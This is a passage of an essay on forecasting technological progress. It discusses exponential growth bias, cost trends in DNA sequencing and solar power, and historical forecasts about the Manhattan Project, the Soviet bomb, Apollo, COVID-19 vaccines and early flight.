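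Other participants estimated how long the faster-spreading disease would take to reach a million cases. The median answer was 30 days, which was correct, whether they were given percentages or doubling times. Only 42% of those given percentages and 21% of those given doubling times overestimated the time.

This matters for the genome because predicting a completion date means estimating a time, and people seem to be much less biased about times than about quantities. However, the researchers had told participants how fast the disease was growing, while a biologist in 1985 had to notice that sequencing was growing exponentially, estimate the rate and decide whether it would last.

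### Whether experts share the bias

The bias may affect decisions outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) linked it to American households' borrowing and saving. Stango and Zinman measured the bias with a survey question about the interest rate implied by a set of loan repayments. A $1,000 loan repaid with $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments has an interest rate of about 35% a year, because the borrower holds the full $1,000 only for the first month. Someone might think the rate is 20%. The more households underestimated such rates, the more they borrowed and the less they saved, even after the economists accounted for many other household characteristics. This correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

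None of these studies tested scientists forecasting progress in their own field. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* comes somewhat closer. It compared people from the humanities with people from the formal sciences, before and after a short lesson. Both groups did equally badly before the lesson, which suggests that mathematical training alone offers little protection against the bias, but the formal sciences group learned more from the lesson. This is weak evidence that a geneticist who works with sequencing data every week would misjudge its growth.

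*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) also uses the original 1975 experiment as a case study of how flawed research can become influential. The pandemic studies found the same pattern with different methods, so the general finding doesn't depend on the 1975 data. But the pollution question is unrealistic, because real pollution is unlikely to grow 7,000-fold in nine years. Some psychologists think that people who give low answers are sensibly assuming that the growth will slow down, as most growth does. On that view, the assumption produces good forecasts when growth slows and errors when it doesn't.

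Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts of technology cost and performance find many of them inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside the experts' range too often. Forecasts can be overconfident without being pessimistic, so finding out whether experts also underestimate how fast technologies improve requires comparing their forecasts with what happened to particular technologies.

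### Sequencing costs after 2003

Sequencing prices fell even faster after the genome project than during it. Discover reported in 2010 that an Illumina machine could read a human genome in eight days for about $10,000. At the project's prices in late 2002, the sequencing alone would have cost about $270 million. The price therefore halved about every six months over those seven or eight years. The comparison favors the later machines, because their users could match fragments against the finished human sequence instead of assembling a genome from scratch.

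In 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 human genomes in ten days for no more than $10,000 each. It later lowered the cost limit to $1,000 per genome, allowed 30 days and demanded greater accuracy. In August 2013 it cancelled the competition, known as the Archon Genomics X Prize, before any team had competed. Peter Diamandis, who led the foundation, said companies could already sequence a genome for under $5,000 in a few days, so a prize was no longer needed to drive progress.

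The organisers had underestimated how fast prices would fall without the prize. But nobody won it, and no team showed it could meet the conditions on speed, accuracy and price together. Some forecasts from the same period were too optimistic. In 2010 Pacific Biosciences, another sequencing company, expected its technology to map a genome in 15 minutes for less than $1,000 within three years. Three years later, the price Diamandis gave was still several times higher.

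Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, and DNA sequencing improved the fastest. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages. The slow and fast years are one standard deviation from the average, so a typical year falls between them.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve | Slow year | Fast year |
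|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months | −1% | −81% |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months | −23% | −59% |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months | −23% | −52% |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years | +5% | −22% |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | cost rising | +42% | −9% |

Sequencing was also the most erratic of these technologies. Its price might hardly change in one year and fall by four-fifths in another. Farmer and Lafond found across their data that the faster a technology improved, the more its progress varied from year to year. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but it means that the steepest trends, where pessimistic forecasts are most wrong, are also the hardest to extrapolate.

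### Forecasting from a trend

Moore's law was originally a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a computer chip would double every two years. Researchers now apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, ties cost to experience instead of time, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

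Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by using only earlier data to forecast later costs that were already known. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why their results are so similar. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the total ever made, and that total doubles at regular intervals. Both laws then predict the same steady fall in cost. For solar modules, the total had been doubling about every 2.2 years, and cost fell by 23% with each doubling. That works out at 11% a year, the same rate that the price history alone gives.

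Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when somebody plans to change how much a factory or a country produces. If making more units causes costs to fall, a government can speed up the fall by buying more. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causal relationship is not, since cheaper products also sell more. Their test also supplied Wright's law with the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law on their 51 technologies.

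Farmer and Lafond's most useful result for forecasters is a way to calculate how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They take the logarithm of each year's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a steady subtraction. They average the last m yearly changes to get the trend, then extend it from the latest cost. They assume that costs follow a random walk with drift, in which each year's log cost is the previous year's plus the trend and an unpredictable shock. In this model the effect of a shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises a product's cost by 20%, the forecast starts again from the higher cost.

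In the simplest version, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost, τ years ahead, is

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. A further correction applies when m is small. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks accumulating. The second, τ²/m, comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, an error that a forecaster repeats every year. With five yearly changes to go on, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

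The formula gives very different ranges for the estimates in the table. Over five years, the trend for solar modules predicts a 39% fall in price, with a one-standard-deviation range from 13% to 58%. The trend for sequencing, measured over 13 years of data, predicts a fall to 1/67 of the starting price, with a range from 1/7 to 1/600.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 of their technologies, using only six years of data at a time to make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Longer forecasts slightly overestimated progress, though few technologies had enough data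 to test this.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because it excluded 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster today can't know whether a promising technology will turn out to be like these. Lafond and colleagues admit a similar weakness in their own data, which came from published examples and probably over-represent technologies that fit the pattern.

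### Experts against trends in solar power

Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost 82 cents. Energy researchers had often surveyed experts about future costs, so the experts' estimates could be compared with trend forecasts.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. One was expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible costs and how likely they think each is. The other used models based on versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, with forecasts made as if from various past years. The team checked both against real costs in 2019, and the models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central estimates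 were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission research summary. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

But Meng and colleagues found that all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. A model that assumes a steady percentage fall reduced the pessimism but didn't remove it, so straight-line thinking was not the whole problem. Meng and colleagues think the energy sector itself changed, as governments adopted policies to support clean energy and markets responded. Nobody could have found that change by extending the earlier trend, so even a careful forecaster using that method would have made some of the same error as the experts.

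Experts may also have had social reasons to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years risk being "laughed out of the room", although solar costs have already fallen that fast. Even an expert who understands exponential growth could therefore give a cautious number.

Experts have continued to underestimate the fastest-moving technologies. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, notes that many cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But experts have been too optimistic about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Exponential growth bias can't explain that error, because nuclear costs were rising.

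A trend model also needs past data to extend, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source of information on an emerging technology. In that case it may help to ask them something easier than what it will cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which researchers asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised for its site, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with real costs. Three technologies are a small test, but the method uses what engineers know about a design.

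*The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, found that several defensible versions of Wright's law gave very different projections even with the same learning rate. The versions differ partly in which past production they count. If they count only machines of the same new type, the first few plants double the total several times, and the cost should fall quickly. The projected fall is small if they count every water-splitting machine ever built, because those plants add little to the total.

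### Where doubling misleads

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which is almost indistinguishable from steady doubling while the total is small but later levels off. If the genome teams' total had doubled every year at first, but its growth rate had fallen in proportion to the share of the work left, going from 6% to 99% would have taken over ten years, compared with four years of steady doubling. The actual growth did slow, though less than this. The share of the genome that met the final standard of accuracy quadrupled from 6% to 24% in the 20 months to June 2000, then took 34 months to quadruple again.

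Costs can also stop falling when they reach the price of raw materials. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the material in most panels, became much more expensive. Gambhir told Quartz that these prices could have floors they "smash into on their way down". A forecaster who expects a floor should say what will cause it and what the price will be, since people who expected solar to stop getting cheaper were wrong for decades.

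Doubling also misleads forecasters when the quantity that doubles isn't the one that matters. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar installation have fallen more slowly than the price of the modules. If modules make up half the cost of a system, even free modules would only halve that cost. Discover made a similar argument in 2010 against Kurzweil's prediction of a technological singularity, when progress would become incomprehensibly fast. It noted that genome sequencing had improved faster than computing but had led to almost no drugs.

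Even within sequencing, the forecast depended on the measure used. In 1998, draft sequence was accumulating in public databases about twice as fast as finished sequence. NHGRI explained that machines did most of the work of producing a draft, while closing the gaps took more labour. The project had covered 97% of the genome by June 2000 but took almost three more years to finish, so a forecaster tracking coverage would have expected it to end too early.

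Both projection formulas fail badly when the last part of a job is harder than the rest. In April 2003 about 92% of the whole genome was done. With a doubling time of one year, the formula for growing work gives a little over six weeks for the remaining 8%. The average pace since 1990 gives about 13 months. The remaining 8% took nineteen years, because much of it was the repeated DNA that the project had set aside.

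## Forecasts that hold methods, money and effort fixed

Extending a trend assumes that work will keep speeding up as it has so far. Sometimes the pace jumps because a government decides to spend far more or a rival starts work on the same goal. A careful forecast based on the current budget and methods will then be too pessimistic, even if the earlier trend showed no sign of the jump.

### Work, people and output

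For work that people can divide among themselves,

time = work / (people × output per person).

Gilbert, for example, estimated that the human genome would take 30,000 person-years, or 15 years with 2,000 people. His estimate of a hundred years with no special effort corresponds to about 300 people.

The number of people, the output of each person and the amount of work can all change. Money pays for more people, and better methods raise what each of them produces, as automation did for sequencing. A rival such as Celera can bring both. The work can shrink if someone finds a plan that makes a difficult step unnecessary, or copies a solution from another team. The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose a hundred-year job gets five times as many people, each person produces four times as much, and a better plan halves the work. The job then takes 100/(5 × 4 × 2) = 2.5 years. None of the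 three changes is extraordinary, but a forecaster who missed them all would overestimate the time by 97.5 years.

### The Manhattan Project and parallel routes

In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb without turning the whole United States into a factory. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled that when Bohr saw the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, he said the country had done just that. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. If Teller remembered correctly, Bohr was roughly right about the effort needed, and the mistake would have been to conclude that no government would make that effort.

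People who expected a government to make the effort were too optimistic about how long it would take and how much it would cost. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half after that date. The committee also estimated that a plant to separate uranium would cost about £5 million, a tiny fraction of what the Americans spent.

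The main obstacle was getting enough material for a bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which can't sustain the explosive chain reaction that a bomb needs. The useful kind, uranium-235, is chemically almost identical, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. By 1942 scientists had proposed spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing it through porous barriers, or bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. They could also make plutonium, another bomb material, in nuclear reactors. Nobody knew which method would produce enough material first, so the project's leaders paid for several at once.

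If each of n routes has a probability p of working, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If n independent routes each have a probability p of working, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. For four routes with a 30% chance each, that is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one works is about 76%. Someone who examined each route separately would correctly judge that it would probably fail, and could wrongly conclude that the project would too.

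Routes are rarely independent, though. If a bomb had turned out to be physically impossible, every way of making the material would have been useless. The table shows how such a shared problem changes the result. In every row, each of the four routes has a 30% chance of success on its own.

| Chance of a problem that stops every route | Chance that each route works if there is no such problem | Chance that at least one works |
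|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 76% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

In the second row, for example, the chance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁴), or 68%. In the last row the routes always succeed or fail together, so four routes give no better chance than one. A forecaster therefore needs to know why each route might fail as well as how likely it is to fail.

Trying several routes in parallel also shortens the expected wait when every route is certain to succeed. Suppose a route could take anywhere from two to ten years, with every duration equally likely. One route takes six years on average. If four teams try independent routes, the fastest takes 3.6 years on average. If several teams are trying and only one needs to succeed, a forecaster who estimates how long a typical team will take will overestimate the wait.

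The Manhattan Project didn't quite fit the formula's assumptions. Its leaders dropped the centrifuge and later added a separation method that used heat. No separation plant could produce enough uranium-235 in time by itself, so engineers fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into another. Methods that had started as alternatives became stages of a single process, which produced enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

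Plutonium provided a separate route, but in 1944 physicists found that the plutonium from their reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had planned. They had to develop a much harder design, which compressed the plutonium with explosives. If they had failed, uranium would still have worked in the simple design.

### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA report issued five days earlier still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The test came 3.8 years before the most probable date and almost a year before the earliest possible one.

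Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful, and one before 1951 almost impossible. Steury remarks that further analysis made the projections more precise but less accurate.

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They based their timetable on the American programme and treated uranium as the limit on Soviet progress. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which contained at least 50% uranium, while Soviet engineers often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. Export controls were also supposed to keep equipment out of Soviet hands. British intelligence reasoned similarly about uranium and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

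But the Soviet government had put far more into the programme than these limits seemed to allow. It was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about, and German scientists were helping to produce uranium metal. Spies had passed on information from the American project, so Soviet physicists had less work to do themselves. The physicists also knew a bomb was possible, which the Americans hadn't known when they started.

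The CIA had evidence of this effort. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked out that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors. But they had estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for such a project, and they trusted that estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly.

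The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told President Truman in July 1948 that the Soviet Union had more uranium than the agency had thought. The agency raised the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

Steury's conclusion that American experience didn't offer a valid timetable for the Soviet programme may be too harsh. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that Soviet scientists had, at best, just reached the stage of the small reactor that the Americans had started in December 1942. They projected forward from there at the American pace and arrived at January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

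In fact the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. The Americans had taken two years and seven and a half months to get from their first reactor to their first test. Adding that interval to the Soviet start date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the real test. The close match was partly luck, since espionage helped the Soviet programme while poor ore and war damage held it back. Most of the error in the forecast came from the three and a half years that the analysts added to the American timetable because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

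### Apollo

In December 1959 NASA (1959) published a long-range plan that put a crewed flight to the moon "beyond 1970". NASA assumed efficient, steady growth and noted that more funding would allow faster progress. A year later, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) forecast the first landing for about 1975, after $26 billion to $38 billion of spending on top of the existing rocket programme. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the moon on 20 July 1969.

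The panel's date depended on a rocket called Nova, which it thought a landing would need. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, the large rocket NASA was developing, and the panel assumed that Nova's development would follow Saturn's by seven years. The panel knew that astronauts might instead assemble a spacecraft in orbit from several smaller launches, but expected this to cost about as much.

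Both the budget and the method changed. President Eisenhower had refused to pay for a Moon landing, and Logsdon writes in *Project Apollo* that in January 1961 there was no sense that his successor, John F. Kennedy, would soon decide otherwise. In April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and an American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. In May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade. Congress quickly approved the money, bringing that year's increase in NASA's budget to 89%.

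NASA never built Nova. In 1962 it chose a plan that John Houbolt, an engineer at its Langley centre, had promoted by writing directly to the agency's general manager. The astronauts would leave their return craft in orbit around the moon and descend in a small separate lander. Since they didn't have to land the fuel and heat shield for the journey home, one Saturn V rocket could launch the whole mission. In the formula, extra money increased the number of people and Houbolt's plan reduced the work. NASA eventually put the cost of Apollo at about $25 billion, while the panel's figures had implied at least $33.5 billion for the whole programme.

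Whether Apollo landed early depends on which schedule is used. In September 1962 Kennedy asked about moving the landing forward to 1966. NASA's head, James Webb, replied in an October letter (NASA, 1962) that the current target was late 1967 and that the chance of meeting a target set so far ahead was "no better than fifty-fifty". Webb wanted a difficult date because it would drive the work. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* reports that he had also persuaded the White House to set an easier public deadline by promising a landing by the end of the decade, two years after the date in NASA's original estimates.

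| Forecast or schedule | Date given for a landing | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
| NASA long-range plan, December 1959 | beyond 1970 | at least +1.4 |
| President's Science Advisory Committee, December 1960 | about 1975 | about +5.5 |
| NASA working group, February 1961 | 1968 to 1971 | correct range |
| Kennedy's deadline, May 1961 | end of 1969 | +0.4 |
| NASA target, October 1962 | late 1967 | about −1.7 |
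| Internal NASA review, September 1963 | late 1971 | about +2.3 |

Apollo beat Kennedy's deadline by five months but missed its own target by more than a year and a half, despite unusually strong political support and priority access to scarce resources.

The 1963 review shows how a forecast can turn out too pessimistic because people act on it. George Mueller, who had just taken charge of crewed spaceflight at NASA, asked two engineers outside Apollo to assess its progress. They thought a Moon landing by the end of the decade was unlikely at acceptable risk. About a month later, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) dropped the usual practice of testing a rocket one stage at a time and ordered NASA to fly the complete Saturn V from its first launch. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, later said that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969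 without this change, so the reviewers may well have been right about the plan they examined.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Vaccines had taken over ten years to develop on average, according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. By the middle of 2020, most experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine much sooner. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) reported estimates of 12 to 18 months for a fast-tracked vaccine.

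For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 specialists, with a median of 25 years' experience, when three milestones would occur. Each specialist gave a best guess and the earliest and latest dates they thought likely. The table compares the typical answers, as reported in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened in the United States.

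| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | Dec 2020 | Mar 2021 | July 2021 | Nov 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | Feb 2021 | Mar or Apr 2021 | Dec 2021 | Dec 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | Sept or Oct 2021 | July 2022 | Apr 2021 |

All three milestones came before the soonest date experts typically gave. This counts as one surprise, because early success in the trials brought everything else forward. The experts were still much closer than a forecast based on the historical average would have been. Their best guess for the first vaccinations was three or four months too late, whereas a ten-year wait from January 2020 would have ended in 2030.

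They had clearly not assumed that vaccine development would continue at its normal pace. Developers usually finish one phase of trials before paying for the next, and wait for good results before expanding production. In 2020, developers overlapped the phases, and governments paid them to manufacture doses before regulators had approved a vaccine. If trials and preparations for manufacturing each take a year, doing both at once saves a year. Companies seldom do this with their own money, because a failed trial would leave them with doses that nobody can use.

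The survey didn't establish why the experts' dates were still too late, but one likely reason is that they allowed for setbacks. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that the first large North American trial would find no benefit, or even harm. Instead, Pfizer announced in November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, though one trial can't show whether 40% was too high. A forecaster who allows for failure will give a later date than one who assumes success, and will look pessimistic whenever the trial succeeds.

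The world also had several chances of success. At the time of the survey, three vaccines had reached the final phase of trials and 19 were in earlier phases (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*). If each of the three had a 60% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would work. The true figure was probably lower, because nearly all the leading vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus. If antibodies against that protein hadn't protected people, most of the vaccines would have failed.

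For the 2022 paper, Kane and colleagues also put the same questions to about 2,000 members of the public in the United States and Canada. Their median dates were within three months of the experts', which is a reason not to blame expertise for the error, although the public thought setbacks considerably more likely. US officials, who had been predicting a vaccine for early 2021, came closer than the experts, even though Stephen Broomell, one of the researchers, had contrasted the experts' forecasts with "overly optimistic government projections".

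### What extra effort can't speed up

The formula at the start of this section assumes that twice as many people can do a job in half the time. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training from the people already doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190.

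A simple model shows how this can make a project slower. Suppose that each person loses 1% of their working time for every colleague on the team. The total output of n people is then

n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1)).

Ten people do the work of 9.1, fifty do the work of 25.5, and seventy-five do the work of only 19.5. Adding 25 people to a team of fifty would therefore lengthen a 100-person-year job from 3.9 years to 5.1. Large projects avoid this by splitting the work into parts that need little coordination. Sequencing centres could read different stretches of the genome without talking constantly, but programmers working on closely connected parts of one system have to talk constantly.

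Extra money also saves less time as a project gets closer to its fastest possible pace. David Bell, Kennedy's budget director, compared several Apollo schedules in *Memorandum for the President* in November 1962. His figures for 1963 to 1967 add up to $15.1 billion for a landing in late 1967. A landing in mid-1967 would have cost the same overall, but NASA would have spent some of the money sooner. A landing six months before that, in late 1966, would have raised the total to $16.9 billion and required heavy overtime, parallel work on alternative components, and a schedule with no room for a serious test failure. Bell and Webb both doubted that the late 1966 date was worth it.

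Some steps take a fixed time however many people work on them, so a better formula is

time = fixed waits + work / (people × output per person).

Even unlimited effort can't make a project shorter than its fixed waits. Pfizer began the final phase of its Covid-19 vaccine trial on 27 July 2020. American regulators wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the participants, and the doses were three weeks apart. If every volunteer had joined on the first day, the data would have been ready in mid-October. Regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December, so once the final phase had begun, more money could have saved two months at most.

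The wait for evidence that the vaccine worked was easier to shorten. The trial could produce a result only after enough volunteers had caught COVID-19, and doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the time that takes. Pfizer enrolled more than 40,000. The result also came sooner because infections rose steeply that autumn, which the people running the trial could not control.

More effort helps least when a goal still needs an insight. George Low's working group at NASA concluded in February 1961 that a moon landing required "no invention or breakthrough", and research on related coronaviruses had already shown Covid-19 vaccine developers which protein to target. Nobody has had that advantage with HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since spent billions of dollars and tried many approaches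 without producing a licensed vaccine. Parallel teams improve the chance that somebody will have the missing idea, but they may do no better than one team if they all rely on the same mistaken theory.

### Whether these forecasts were wrong

NASA's 1959 plan was an explicitly conditional forecast of what the agency could do with steady funding. Kennedy then provided much more money. Such forecasts help whoever controls the budget. Bell's memo, for example, gave Kennedy a date for each level of spending and left the choice to him.

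An outside observer who wants to know when something will happen also has to estimate how likely the budget is to change. Suppose that in December 1960 a forecaster had given a 15% chance to a Moon landing in 1969 through a crash programme, and an 85% chance to a landing in 1975 without one. The weighted average of those dates is early 1974, less than a year before 1975, so even a sensible forecast would have looked several years too pessimistic after Kennedy's decision. It would still have been better than a prediction of 1975 alone, because people would have learned from it that a landing in the 1960s was possible and what might bring it about.

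The CIA can't use the same defence. Truman wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, so a large part of the analysts' job was to estimate the scale of the Soviet effort. They had good evidence that it was bigger than they had assumed, but they explained the evidence away.

The defence also fails for a forecast that people use to decide whether to fund a project. Gilbert gave his estimate of a hundred years as a reason to make a special effort. Anyone who took the same estimate as evidence that the project was hopeless was assuming that Congress wouldn't fund it, which was the question Congress had to decide.

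## How expertise and incentives shape a forecast

Experts have also been badly wrong about goals that needed very little money. In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article explaining why he saw little hope for flying machines. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. By their own estimate, they had spent less than $1,000.

### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases like this in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), long passages of which appear in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025). Clarke divided them into two groups. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for an important one that is still undiscovered.

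One of his examples of a failure of nerve is a 1926 calculation by Professor A. W. Bickerton. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive couldn't lift even itself into space, so shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible". His numbers were right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket burns nearly all of it close to the Earth and passes the energy to a small payload, so by his numbers each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine. Rocket pioneers had already pointed out that other fuels hold more energy.

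Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Scientists later found out with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off. Clarke faults Comte for ruling out that anyone would find a way, not for failing to foresee the instrument.

Clarke's law, which he drew from such cases, is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke thought this happened because "too great a burden of knowledge can clog the wheels of imagination". Experts know in detail why each current method fails, but like everyone else, they can't know how a method that doesn't exist yet would work.

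A little arithmetic shows how this could mislead a careful person. Let a be the chance that some known method will work by a given date, and b the chance that someone will find a new method that works by then. If the two are independent, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose an expert correctly estimates that known methods have a 2% chance of reaching a goal, and the chance that a new method will succeed is really 30%. The overall chance of success is about 31%, but an expert who considers only known methods will say 2%. An amateur who wrongly thinks the known methods have a 20% chance will be closer, through ignorance. Technical knowledge doesn't help the expert estimate the chance that a new method will succeed, which has to be based on something like how often people have overcome similar obstacles.

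Clarke never counted how often distinguished scientists were right when they said something couldn't be done. His chapter on imagination, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), describes a project that deserved some doubt, Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. Anyone who predicted in 1842 that Babbage would never finish it was right. He spent decades trying to build it and failed because, in Clarke's view, nobody could yet make parts precisely enough.

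Clarke also claimed that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". This is hard to test, because believers can always say that people didn't want an unachieved goal enough. One of his main examples is Vannevar Bush, the head of America's wartime research, who told senators in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile missile would be impossible "for many years". A Soviet missile first flew that far in August 1957, nearly twelve years later, so Bush was arguably right about the timing. He made a much worse mistake in advising the public to leave such weapons out of its thinking.

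### Newcomb and the Wrights on flight

Newcomb's arguments survive in full, so we can see where they went wrong. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and tall as the other. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. He concluded that small machines have the advantage, and that a watchmaker would build the first successful one, which would "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

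The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed. The larger machine can support itself if it flies √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. That takes more engine power per pound, which was difficult to achieve but not impossible. Engineers can also change the design when they build something larger. Alexander Graham Bell made this objection at the time, and Newcomb accepted it but couldn't see how to combine the force of many small machines.

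Newcomb thought a machine that could carry a man would need a new metal. A sheet of it twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs just over a ton but is far too floppy. The Wrights didn't need such a sheet, because they stretched cloth over a wooden frame braced with wire.

He also worried about landing. In the October 1903 article, quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he argued that only its speed holds an aeroplane up, so once it stops it "falls a dead mass". But the Wrights had already made hundreds of flights in gliders, which have no engine and land safely.

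These are failures of nerve in Clarke's sense, since the facts were available. But they don't support his explanation that experts know too much. Newcomb was an expert on the motion of the planets and knew too little about flying. Samuel Langley, an astronomer slightly older than Newcomb, had flown a steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre in 1896. In an article reprinted by Library of America (2013), he announced that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" and that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He was right, although his full-sized machine crashed twice in late 1903.

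Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. In his best-known sentence, reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he denied that any combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. But according to Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that natural forces discovered in the twentieth century would let people fly between continents. His forecast was still wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were already known, and by October 1905 they had flown 24 miles. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about a flight made in 1911, already cited Newcomb's sentence as an example of a failed prediction.

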